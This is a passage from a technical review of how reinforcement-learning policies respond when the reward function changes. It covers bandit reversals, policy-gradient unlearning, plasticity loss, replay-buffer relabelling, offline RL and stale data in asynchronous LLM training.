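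The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, and Song and colleagues also told the model when to explore and when to build on its best answers. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically for in-context RL, so larger models may use the scores more.

Tests with an actual reversal also suggest that adaptation is unreliable. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a two-armed bandit with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped after 50 trials. Although its training data included a similar task with several reversals, Centaur moved away from the old arm only weakly, and its behaviour varied widely between runs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a card-sorting test where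 the rule changes without warning, a model made more errors from persisting with an old rule than errors of other kinds. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the player learns that the rule has changed only by getting an answer wrong.

Training can improve a language model's ability to adapt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three attempts at each task. The model could read its earlier attempts and its own written reflections on them, and training credited an early attempt with part of the reward from later ones. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts with the results of the best ordinary RL method, which trained on single attempts.

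| Task | Ordinary RL, one attempt | Ordinary RL, three attempts | Meta-RL, one attempt | Meta-RL, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the tasks, the meta-trained model did worse on the first attempt, as we would expect if it had learned to give up some early success for information. These results show that a model can learn from failure, but they don't show that it can detect a changed reward, because the task stayed the same over the three attempts. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar method, which it extends to settings with several agents, but trains only on the reward from the final attempt.

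### In what sense the policy optimises reward

The frozen recurrent network on the swapping arms chooses whichever arm has the higher expected reward given its history, and it still does so when the reward function changes. In this behavioural sense, it optimises reward, even though its training algorithm used reward only to adjust parameters.

The description holds only for the kinds of reward used in training. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on arms with opposite payouts did worse on arms with unrelated payouts, because they had learned to treat a failure from one arm as evidence that the other was good. If both of the swapping arms started paying 0.1, our network would keep switching between them, because it learned its rule when one arm was always good.

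Within that range, the network uses past rewards as evidence. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, nine arms gave a reward of 1, one target arm gave 5, and an eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount identifying the target. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that the second arm was the target. Each episode lasted five pulls. The trained network chose the eleventh arm first, for an average reward of 0.55, although a random choice among the others would have averaged 1.4. It then chose the target four times, for an average total of 20.55, while searching the other ten arms one by one would give about 11. A reward of 0.2 from the eleventh arm was as useful to the network as a reward of 0.9, because either one identified the target.

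A policy can infer which reward is active without valuing that reward. For example, three different policies could learn a bandit task in which the good arm swaps. One tries to maximise the reward number in its input. Another tries to pull the good arm and uses the number to tell which arm that is. The third counts failures and switches after four, without representing a goal. All three behave the same way in training, so the training reward cannot favour one over another.

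The three policies could behave differently if we added a button that sets the number in the input to 1 without either arm paying out. A policy that aims at the number would have a reason to press it, but a policy that aims at the good arm would not, and the failure counter has no rule for buttons. None of the bandit experiments offered the network such a choice, so their results are compatible with all three policies.

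## How quickly gradient training unlearns an old reward

A policy that does not receive rewards as input needs further training to follow a new reward. Ordinary gradient training has no built-in way to remove the old reward's influence, which fades only as fast as new gradients undo it.

### Reversing the reward on two arms

Take Left and Right alone from the three-action example. Reward 1 pays 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and reward 2 does the opposite. The policy again stores one number per arm, called a logit, and a softmax (exponentiating and rescaling) turns the logits into probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of arm a:

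π(a) · [ r(a) − r̄ ]

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing arm a, r̄ is the current policy's average reward, p is the probability of choosing Right, and η is the learning rate.

1. Under reward 1 the average reward is 1 − p, so the gradient for Right is p · (0 − (1 − p)) = −p(1 − p).
2. The gradient for Left is (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)) = p(1 − p).
3. Each step therefore moves the gap between the logits by 2ηp(1 − p) in favour of Left.
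4. Under reward 2 the average reward is p, and the same calculation gives 2ηp(1 − p) in favour of Right.

The two gradients are equal and opposite at any setting of the logits. Training on reward 2 therefore moves the policy back along the same path at the same speed. Undoing T steps and returning the logits to their starting values takes T steps, plus a few more because each step has a finite length.

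The table shows the reversal after 100,000 steps of reward 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and exact gradients.

| Steps of reward 2 | Probability of Right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 50,000 | 0.1% |
| 90,000 | 0.5% |
| 99,000 | 6% |
| 99,900 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 101,000 | 94% |

The policy's behaviour barely changes for the first nine-tenths of the reversal. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the policy is nearly certain, so the logits change slowly. This makes behaviour a poor guide to how much of the old reward's effect remains. If we froze one copy of the policy at the switch and another 90,000 steps later, both would choose Left more than 99% of the time, but the second would need only another 10,000 steps of training to reach even odds.

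The mirror image is exact only if the two rewards add up to the same amount for every arm. Doubling reward 2 halves the unlearning time, and adding the arm Middle, which pays 0.6 under both rewards, breaks the symmetry. With two arms, the summed-value updates that average past rewards also need T rounds to undo T rounds of training, although their logits move at a constant speed.

### When the learner has to sample

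Computing the exact gradient requires the reward for every arm, but in practice a learner usually observes only the reward for the arm it pulled. The simplest sampled method multiplies that reward by the gradient of the chosen arm's log-probability. Under reward 2, pulling Left gives a reward of 0, so only pulling Right changes the logits.

After 100,000 steps of reward 1, the policy pulls Right about once in 2,000 steps. The reversal depends on about 430 pulls of Right out of roughly 100,000. The sampled learner still roughly follows the timetable above, because the learning rate is so small that each pull changes the policy little and the randomness averages out.

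A larger learning rate makes the outcome much less predictable. At 0.4, the same first phase leaves Right with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Each pull of Right then multiplies its odds by about 2.2, so the time to recover depends mostly on when the first few pulls happen. The sampled learner needs about 145,000 steps on average to reach even odds, with a standard deviation of about 90,000. If the second phase lasted only 50,000 steps, more than half of runs would end without trying Right once, and their final policies would show no sign that the reward had changed.

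A bonus for randomness puts a floor under the rarer arm. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). For τ = 0.2, Right keeps a probability of about 0.7% under reward 1 however long training lasts. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01, reversal then takes about 4,500 steps, even if reward 1 applied for ten million. The price is that the policy goes on choosing the worse arm 0.7% of the time. (The point matters for language models too, if repeated RLHF makes their outputs less varied.)

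*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) derives how large the bonus should be when the reward keeps changing. The loss per round has two parts, one proportional to the drift divided by the bonus weight and the other proportional to the weight itself. Their sum is smallest when the weight grows with the square root of the drift, so four times the drift calls for twice the weight. The drift can't be observed directly, so the method estimates it from the errors in the agent's value predictions. In tests of four algorithm variants on 12 tasks, some with changing goals and others with changing dynamics or physics, agents recovered faster from abrupt changes with this method than with the usual ways of setting the bonus.

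### Corners

With three or more arms, a softmax learner can also shift probability toward the wrong arm, even with exact gradients. Mei and colleagues use arms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 to compare two starting policies that both choose the worst arm 94% of the time. The gradients in the table come from the formula above.

| Starting probabilities (arms paying 1, 0.9, 0.1) | Gradient for the best arm | Gradient for the second-best arm | Result |
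|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1%, 94% | 0.042 | 0.007 | Close to optimal after 100 steps |
| 1%, 5%, 94% | 0.009 | 0.038 | More than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best arm |

In the second case, the policy quickly shifts to the arm with reward 0.9 because it already chooses that arm more often. It then stays in a corner, a policy that chooses one arm almost all the time. In another run with five arms, Mei and colleagues found that the learner stayed near a poor corner for about 8 million iterations. An entropy bonus with τ = 0.2 made it converge much faster.

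They also prove that the learner's reward always approaches the best possible eventually. After t steps, its shortfall is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best arm during training. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if c is 0.1%, the bound is uninformative for the first million steps.

The reward stayed fixed in all these runs, and only the starting policy was bad. Changing the reward also gives the learner a bad starting policy, because training on the old reward has determined which alternatives the policy still tries. In the three-action example, long training on reward 1 leaves Middle roughly 2.5 times as likely as Right. After the switch to reward 2, Middle's logit at first grows about 1.5 times as fast as Right's, so the policy moves to Middle before Right.

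Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* why a policy can be slow to leave a corner, where one arm has nearly all the probability. Each logit moves at a rate equal to the arm's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best arm has a large advantage but a tiny probability. Arms worse than the corner arm lower the average, which can give the corner arm a positive advantage, so its logit grows too. Suppose the arms paying 1, 0.9 and 0.1 have probabilities of 0.1%, 98% and 1.9%. The logit of the second arm then grows about 130 times as fast as that of the best one. With only two arms, the corner arm's logit cannot grow after a reversal, because no arm is worse than it.

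Their remedy gives each arm's contribution to the gradient a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the arm's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, −log π(a), which is high for rare actions. At the default setting, an action with probability 1% gets a weight of 0.98 if its advantage is 0.85, and 0.09 if its advantage is −0.5. Rare bad actions therefore mostly stop reinforcing the arm that the policy nearly always picks. Mei and Osband prove that, in the limit where the weight is 1 for positive advantages and 0 for negative ones, the time to move away from such a policy grows only with the logarithm of how lopsided it was, whereas ordinary policy gradient can take exponentially long.

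Their test on images of handwritten digits is closer to a change of objective. They first trained a network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for the right digit. Over 100 runs per setting, the final error of ordinary policy gradient rose steadily with the number of steps spent on the wrong digit, while the weighted method's error stayed flat.

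The guarantee covers only policies with separate logits for each state. Mei and Osband give a counterexample in which one parameter sets the probability of the same action in two equally likely states. The action's reward is +10 in one state and −100 in the other. Ordinary policy gradient correctly drives the probability to zero. The limiting form of their method discards the negative term, so the probability settles at 1/11 and the policy loses about 4 per episode on average. Large networks share nearly all their parameters across situations, so the digit experiment is better evidence about them than the theorem.

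### Recency in value learning

Some learners store an estimate of what each action is worth instead of a probability. After each reward r, the learner moves the estimate Q for the action it took by a fixed fraction α of the error:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Each update multiplies the existing Q by 1 − α, so a reward seen n updates ago has weight α(1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, the latest reward has a weight of 10%, one from ten updates ago has 3.5%, and all rewards more than 22 updates old together have less than 10%. If α is instead 1/t at update t, all rewards have equal weight and Q is their plain average, which responds to a change more and more slowly as training continues.

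Suppose such a learner picks the arm with the higher estimate, but chooses at random on 10% of steps. After a long time under reward 1, Left's estimate is close to 1 and Right's is close to 0. Once reward 2 starts, Left's estimate falls below 0.1 within about 22 pulls, and one pull of Right raises its estimate to 0.1. The learner typically switches within a few dozen steps, whether reward 1 lasted a thousand steps or a million.

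But n counts updates to that particular estimate, so the old reward's effect on it does not fade with time alone. Without the random choices, Left's estimate would sink towards 0 without ever dropping below Right's, and the learner would keep pulling Left because Right's estimate still reflected reward 1. In an MDP, the learner also adds the estimated value of the next state to the reward before updating, so the estimated value of a maze square ten steps from the exit reflects the old exit reward until the correction has spread back through the squares between.

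### When the network itself stops learning

All these calculations assume that a learner with the right data and enough steps can reach the new best policy. Neural networks do not always meet that assumption. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a "primacy bias", the tendency of deep RL agents to rely on early interactions and neglect useful later evidence. They attribute it to overfitting, because the agents train repeatedly on a growing store of experience that is small at first. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved results on Atari games and simulated control tasks, each of which had a fixed reward.

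According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now rely less on overfitting to early data as an explanation and more on effects they can measure inside the network, such as units that stop responding, parameters that keep growing, and internal features that become redundant. They call the general problem loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, which is the loss of what the network had already learned.

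Researchers first reported loss of plasticity in psychology papers around the turn of the century, before deep learning. The main demonstration with modern methods is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024). In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs of similar difficulty. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

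In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers also use in RLHF, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for moving forwards efficiently, and the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change of friction and then worse after each one. When the friction was kept constant, performance still collapsed after about 3 million steps, and by 20 million the robot was failing in every episode. The reward function was the same throughout, so neither a new reward nor a new environment was necessary for the collapse. Even in a fixed environment, an RL policy's own improvement changes the data it learns from.

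Penalising large weights helped in many cases. The most reliable fix was to reinitialise a tiny fraction of the network's least-used units at every step. Both measures restore some of the network's initial ability to adapt.

Of these supervised experiments, the closest to a changed reward are those that keep the inputs the same and change the right answers. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a four-layer network on images of digits with random labels and drew new random labels for every task. Accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they gradually faded the old labels out and the new ones in, accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 increments per transition but still declined with two. When they changed the inputs instead, by reshuffling the pixels for each task, a similar network's accuracy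 fell by only about 10 percentage points over 100 tasks.

Liu and Mou suggest that a sudden change leaves the parameters in a region that is poor for the new task, while a gradual one lets them follow a good solution as it moves. This fits the OpenAI Five engineers' caution in raising team spirit over a day or two in Rerun. Their result is not direct evidence about rewards, though, because a supervised learner is given the right answer and doesn't have to try it first.

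### Plasticity in language models

The evidence for language models is newer and mostly concerns changes in data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters to predict text in eight languages, one after another, and then repeated the cycle. Each language had 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

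Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The amount of training before the decline grew roughly as the 0.83 power of model size, so doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.8. By extrapolation, a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effects were small, often no more than a percent or two in the measure of learning speed, and the extrapolation goes well beyond the largest model tested.

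Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, and these declined too, so sudden switches were not the only cause. None of the internal changes they measured, including inactive units and growing weights, explained the decline in every model. The experiment involved no reward, so for repeated RLHF it suggests at most that a long-trained model may be somewhat harder to change, for reasons unrelated to which reward trained it.

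Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward can shrink the range of problems a language model can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examines this effect in models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns from its own attempts, so the problems it already solves supply most of the rewards, and training reinforces them disproportionately. The reward was the same for every problem, and the imbalance came from sampling. If developers later increased the reward for correct answers to the neglected problems, the model would have few successes to learn from.

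### Learning that never stops

Suppose that the reward keeps changing and the learner keeps up. Which of its successive policies is the learned one? Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to treat the question formally. In brief, a problem is continual RL if the best agents never stop learning. The full definition has four parts:

1. An agent is any rule that gives action probabilities for each possible history of actions and observations.
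2. A basis is a chosen set of agents. For a neural network, it could contain one agent for every possible setting of the parameters.
3. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each history, as gradient descent picks new parameters. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves for ever like a single member.
4. A problem is continual RL, relative to that basis, if none of the best available agents ever stops.

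It follows that no member of the basis is optimal. If one were, the agent that settled on it would be among the best.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with ten MDPs that share their states and actions. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching MDPs, which changes the rewards and transitions, and the state doesn't show which MDP is active. They compared a value learner with a constant α of 0.1 to one whose α shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the constant learner earned more on average. Convergence, which theorists usually want, hurt the other learner's performance in this problem.

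Whether an agent is still learning depends on the basis, the set of policies used to describe it. The recurrent network that receives its rewards as input and changes arms after four failures never stops learning if the basis contains only policies with a fixed preference between the arms, because it keeps moving from one such policy to another. If the basis contains recurrent networks with fixed parameters, the same behaviour is a single member of the basis, and the network has stopped learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, every continual RL problem stops being one under some other basis. They reply to the worry that this makes the definition meaningless by pointing out that designers can't choose the basis freely, because the network they can build and the training method they use fix a natural one.

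For a model trained by gradient descent, that natural basis is the set of parameter settings, and "the learned policy" is whichever setting the developers froze. How this snapshot behaves can depend on when in the run it was taken. In the two-arm reversal, snapshots taken 1,000 steps before and after the midpoint choose Right 6% and 94% of the time, respectively, although they come from one run under one reward function. The choice of snapshot makes little difference if training stops after the policy has settled. If the reward is still changing, no snapshot represents the run better than any other, so a statement about what the policy does or aims at has to specify the snapshot.

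Most developers still freeze their models before releasing them. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue that many developers should stop. In their view, an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex for any policy it can represent to be optimal. One reason they give is that new regulations and shifts in the priorities of the people in charge change the reward function. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for a problem that has been permanently solved, such as checkers.

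Behdin and colleagues give Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handled more than 400 million requests a day, as an example of successful continual learning. Its developers trained it on users' responses to its suggestions and released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated policy made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At that release rate, by the time a day-long behavioural test finishes, the policy it tested is already about a dozen versions old.

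## Old reward labels in stored experience

Further training removes the effect of an old reward only if the training data reflects the new one. Many RL systems train partly on stored experience, in which each step is labeled with the reward that applied when the agent took it. Such a system can keep learning from a reward function after its designers have replaced it.

Stored experience is usually kept in a replay buffer, a large table with one row for each past step. Each row holds the state, action, reward and next state, and the learner trains on rows drawn at random. This lets it use each step many times and helps a neural network retain what it learned about situations the agent now rarely meets. When a first-in-first-out buffer is full, each new row replaces the oldest. Methods that learn from data produced by earlier policies are called off-policy. On-policy methods, such as PPO, train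 on recent data from the current policy and then discard it, so old reward labels affect them much less.

### The average of the stored labels

Suppose the buffer holds n₁ rows for some state–action pair from the time of reward 1, labelled r₁, and n₂ rows from the time of reward 2, labelled r₂. A value learner draws these rows at random and moves its estimate Q a little towards each label. On average, Q stops moving when the two groups of labels push it equally hard in opposite directions:

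n₁(r₁ − Q) + n₂(r₂ − Q) = 0

The solution is the average of the stored labels, which acts as the effective reward for that pair:

Q = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

With more than one state, the learner ends up solving an MDP whose reward function is this average. An old label counts as much as a new one until the buffer deletes it.

Suppose the agent in the three-action example has a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000,000 steps and tries the three actions equally often throughout. After n steps of reward 2, a share n/1,000,000 of each action's labels is new. The effective reward is 1 minus this share for Left, 0.6 for Middle, and the share itself for Right. Middle therefore overtakes Left after 400,000 new steps, and Right overtakes Middle after 600,000. If the buffer never deleted anything and held a million steps at the switch, these changes would come after about 667,000 and 1,500,000 new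 steps, the same proportions as for summed rewards.

Labels are rarely spread so evenly, because an agent trained on reward 1 has mostly chosen Left. Suppose the buffer holds 900,000 old labels for Left and 50,000 each for Middle and Right, and the agent tries all three actions equally often after the switch. Middle's effective reward is still 0.6. The table compares Left and Right.

| Steps of reward 2 | Left, even old labels | Right, even old labels | Left, uneven old labels | Right, uneven old labels |
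|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 400,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 600,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Right's average rises quickly because it has few old labels of 0, while Left's falls slowly because it has many old labels of 1. Right overtakes Left after about 389,000 steps, when both averages are about 0.81, and Middle never leads.

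This depends on the agent trying Right more often than before. If it keeps choosing Left 90% of the time and Middle and Right 5% each, new rows replace old ones in the same proportion for every action, and the switches again come at 400,000 and 600,000 steps. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate would move from Left to Middle after 375,000 steps and stay there. The rewards stored for Right in its buffer would all be zero, and after a million steps the buffer would contain no rows for Right.

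Because the weights differ from one state–action pair to another, the effective reward need not match any single mixture of reward 1 and reward 2. An agent could follow the new reward in states it has revisited since the change and the old reward in the others.

### A reward cut from 4 to 1

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, using agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. One target gave a reward of 4 and another gave 2. Once the agent had learned to go to the first target, they cut that target's reward to 1 without telling the agent, and started all further training episodes in a zone around it that the agent could not leave. To do well from other starting points, the agent had to learn the new reward and still remember the second target, which it no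 longer saw in training.

In one version of the task, an agent called DreamerV2 controlled a jointed arm and saw only images. With a large first-in-first-out buffer, it still predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the first target at the end of training, the value an equal mix of old and new labels would give. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 but had forgotten the reward for the second target. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) had already found the same dilemma. In that study, when the buffer was emptied at the change and refilled with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the agent got the changed reward right but the rest of the environment wrong.

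Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose deleting old rows only where new ones arrive. A network trained at the start estimates which states are close together, meaning that the agent can get from one to the other in few actions. When a new row arrives and its neighbourhood is already full, the buffer drops the oldest row in that neighbourhood. This removes the old labels near the first target but keeps the rows about the second. Agents with this buffer came close to the best possible return after the change. In one task the buffer held about 30,000 rows, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary one. The tasks were small and easy to explore, and only the reward changed. If the transitions changed too, the network's estimates of which states are close could become outdated.

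### Rewriting the labels

When designers change the reward themselves, they can recompute the old labels, which is called relabelling, instead of waiting for the agent to replace them. This requires a reward function that can score stored steps, so it works better with a learned reward model than with user ratings, since users would have to rate everything again.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses relabelling to train simulated robots from preferences, much as in RLHF but with an off-policy algorithm. A teacher compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model changes after every batch of comparisons. After each change, the method rescores every row in the buffer. In one walking task, the teacher made 70 comparisons at a time, up to 1,400 in total, so the reward model changed about 20 times.

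Even the first reward labels need replacing. Before the teacher gives any feedback, the robot explores and is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without relabelling, these stored rewards would still train the robot to seek unfamiliar states after the task had changed to walking.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method, PEBBLE, on a four-legged robot, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance substantially over the same algorithm with its old labels, and the initial exploration improved it further. Earlier work on learning from preferences had mostly used on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward but need more data. On three movement tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. A preference-based version of PPO, an on-policy algorithm, did not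 match PPO trained on the true reward, even with at least as many comparisons.

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) tested the effect of leaving some reward labels fixed. Their method collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels them all with a reward of zero, trains the reward model on them and puts them in the buffer. Each new reward model normally relabels these steps along with the rest. On a simulated walking task, performance was worse when the labels stayed at zero throughout training. They think this was probably because the error in the labels persisted, whereas relabelling could reduce it over time. The error was small to begin with, since random behaviour in these environments earns close to zero under the true reward.

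Another of their experiments is sometimes relevant to the same question, but its result mainly reflects the missing training of the reward model. They put the zero-labelled steps straight into the buffer without first training the reward model on them, then ran PEBBLE as usual. The average final score was 104 (95% confidence interval ±46), about a quarter of the full method's. The method also failed when the stored steps came from a fully trained agent, because a label of zero was then badly wrong.

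### What relabelling leaves in place

In the example with uneven labels, relabelling would change the 50,000 stored tries of Right from 0 to 1 and the 900,000 tries of Left from 1 to 0. Right would then be best before the agent had taken a new step. This works only because the agent had tried Right, since otherwise there would be no Right rows to relabel.

Relabelling replaces the old rewards, but the old policy still determines which states and actions the buffer contains. Suppose the reward in a maze was for reaching the north exit and is now for reaching the south exit. A buffer filled by a good policy for the old reward has many transitions on the way north and few near the south exit. Even if every label is correct, the buffer gives the learner little information about how to get south. The network's value estimates also reflect the old reward until the learner has trained on the new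 labels for a while.

Relabelling can narrow what the learner trains on. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) study agents that receive weights as input, such as how much speed matters compared with saving energy, and should act well for any weights. One technique replaces the weights in a stored row with the trade-off that the agent achieved. For example, if a hopping robot falls over after a few steps, the technique records those steps as though someone had asked for the trade-off they produced. Over many episodes, this concentrates training on the few trade-offs that the agent reaches.

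The technique made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and better in one. Using a blend of 75% requested weights and 25% achieved weights instead returned 16 of the 19 to their original level. Unlike rescoring a buffer with a new reward model, the technique changes which objectives the agent practises. Both can leave a learner with accurate labels but too little variety in its data.

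### Offline learning with wrong labels

The coverage of a dataset can matter more than its reward labels. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and trained about 16,000 agents in all. On many of the datasets, agents trained on the wrong labels still did well, often better than the policy that had collected the data. On a task where a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

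The explanation lies in both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data does not show, because they would otherwise overestimate them. The data often contains longer recordings of good behaviour than of bad, because the recording stops when the robot falls.

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, every label is zero, and the algorithm counts each missing step as −1. A run in which the robot falls after three steps is worth −7, and a run that lasts all ten is worth 0. The algorithm therefore learns to keep the robot upright, although no label rewards this. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the labelled reward among policies that stay within the situations the data covers. If all of those policies are good,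 the labels hardly matter.

Without that bias in the data, agents lose their tolerance for wrong rewards. In the datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, all recordings have the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had collected the data. Agents also needed better reward labels when a dataset mixed many policies, because they could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor.

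The same mechanism can make a learner insensitive to a corrected reward. When an optimal policy collected the data, a learner can stay within the data only by behaving like that policy. If a designer relabelled such a dataset with a new reward and trained a pessimistic algorithm on it, the algorithm could still learn much the same behaviour. Li and colleagues similarly warn that offline RL can pick up social biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily correct them.

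These results also suggest that an offline agent that does the task well may not have learned it from the reward. Li and colleagues suggest training a second agent on deliberately wrong reward labels and comparing the two, which separates the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. The same check would help with a replay buffer after a change of reward, although an agent that can still act, unlike an offline agent, can try things that the data does not cover.

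### Delayed responses in language-model training

Language models are usually trained with on-policy methods or close relatives of them, but by 2026 their training data often came from slightly older versions of the model. A coding agent may take minutes to finish a task, with pauses while its tools run, and the hardware that updates the model would sit idle if it had to wait. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some machines generate responses with the latest copy of the model they have received, while others update the model whenever enough responses are ready. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes the result as two policies, a trainer and a sampler that is k updates older, where k differs from one response to the next.

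*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into the time the model takes to write a response and the time the response then waits in a pool. Long responses become more outdated while the model writes them, so a rule that discards the oldest responses may remove a disproportionate number of hard problems.

A delayed response has a stale policy, but it need not have a stale reward. The two problems need different corrections.

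| What is out of date | Usual correction | What the correction leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that wrote the response | Weight the response by how likely the current policy is to write it, relative to the old one | The score |
| The reward that scored the response | Score it again with the current reward model | Which responses the old policy wrote |

Suppose the old policy wrote a response with probability 2% and the current policy would write it with probability 1%. Its importance weight is then 0.5. If the old reward model scored the response 1 and the new one would score it 0, the weighted reward is 0.5 when it should be 0. Rescoring the response with the new reward model corrects the reward, but the weight is still needed because the old policy was twice as likely to write the response.

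Most recent work addresses only the stale policy. Zhang's analysis, for example, assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) deals with the very large weights that old responses can receive, which make updates noisy. Reweighting responses is not enough in methods that also estimate how good each step was, because those estimates depend on how the old policy finished the response. *COPC* (2026) calls this "advantage staleness" and corrects the estimates as well as the weights. Its gains persisted with data 64 updates old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects a similar bias in the critic, the network that estimates values. It remained stable with data 50 updates old, and each step ran 2.46 times as fast as in synchronous training.

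Delays of this length would matter little if the reward model stayed fixed for a whole round. In a round of 5,000 updates, responses up to 64 updates late could have the previous round's scores for at most the first 1.3% of the round, and scoring each response on arrival would avoid even that. The risk is greater when the reward changes continually, as in *EvoRubrics*, which trains its rubric writer within every training step. The rubric writer would have changed 64 times since scoring a response that is 64 updates old.

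A reward model can also learn old judgements if developers train it on preference comparisons pooled from several rounds of RLHF. Rescoring stored responses would not remove those judgements, because the new scores would come from a model that had learned from the old comparisons.

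## Representations that survive a change of reward

When a designer changes the reward, much of what a learner has stored remains correct. In a replay buffer, only the reward labels go out of date, and the rows still accurately record where each action led. A learner can therefore keep its knowledge of the environment separate from the reward and combine the two only when it chooses an action. It then doesn't have to relearn the environment when the reward changes, as long as the transitions stay the same.

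### Counting future visits

The oldest method of this kind is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan defined in 1993. For a fixed policy, it is a table M whose entry M(s, s′) gives the number of visits to state s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s, with later visits discounted by γ. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

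V(s) = Σ_{s′} M(s, s′) · r(s′)

*Reward Bases* derives this in matrix form. Let r list the rewards of all the states, and let T hold the transition probabilities under the policy. The expected reward is r now, γTr one step later, γ²T²r two steps later, and so on:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

Here I is the identity matrix. M depends on the policy, the transitions and γ, but not on the reward.

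Suppose an agent expects 2.5 discounted visits to room A and 1.2 to room B. If each visit to A gives a reward of 1 and each visit to B gives 0, the agent's current state has a value of 2.5. If the designer swaps the rewards, the agent can immediately calculate the new value, 1.2. An ordinary value learner stores only the 2.5, without recording which room it came from, so it has to learn the new value from experience.

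### Successor features

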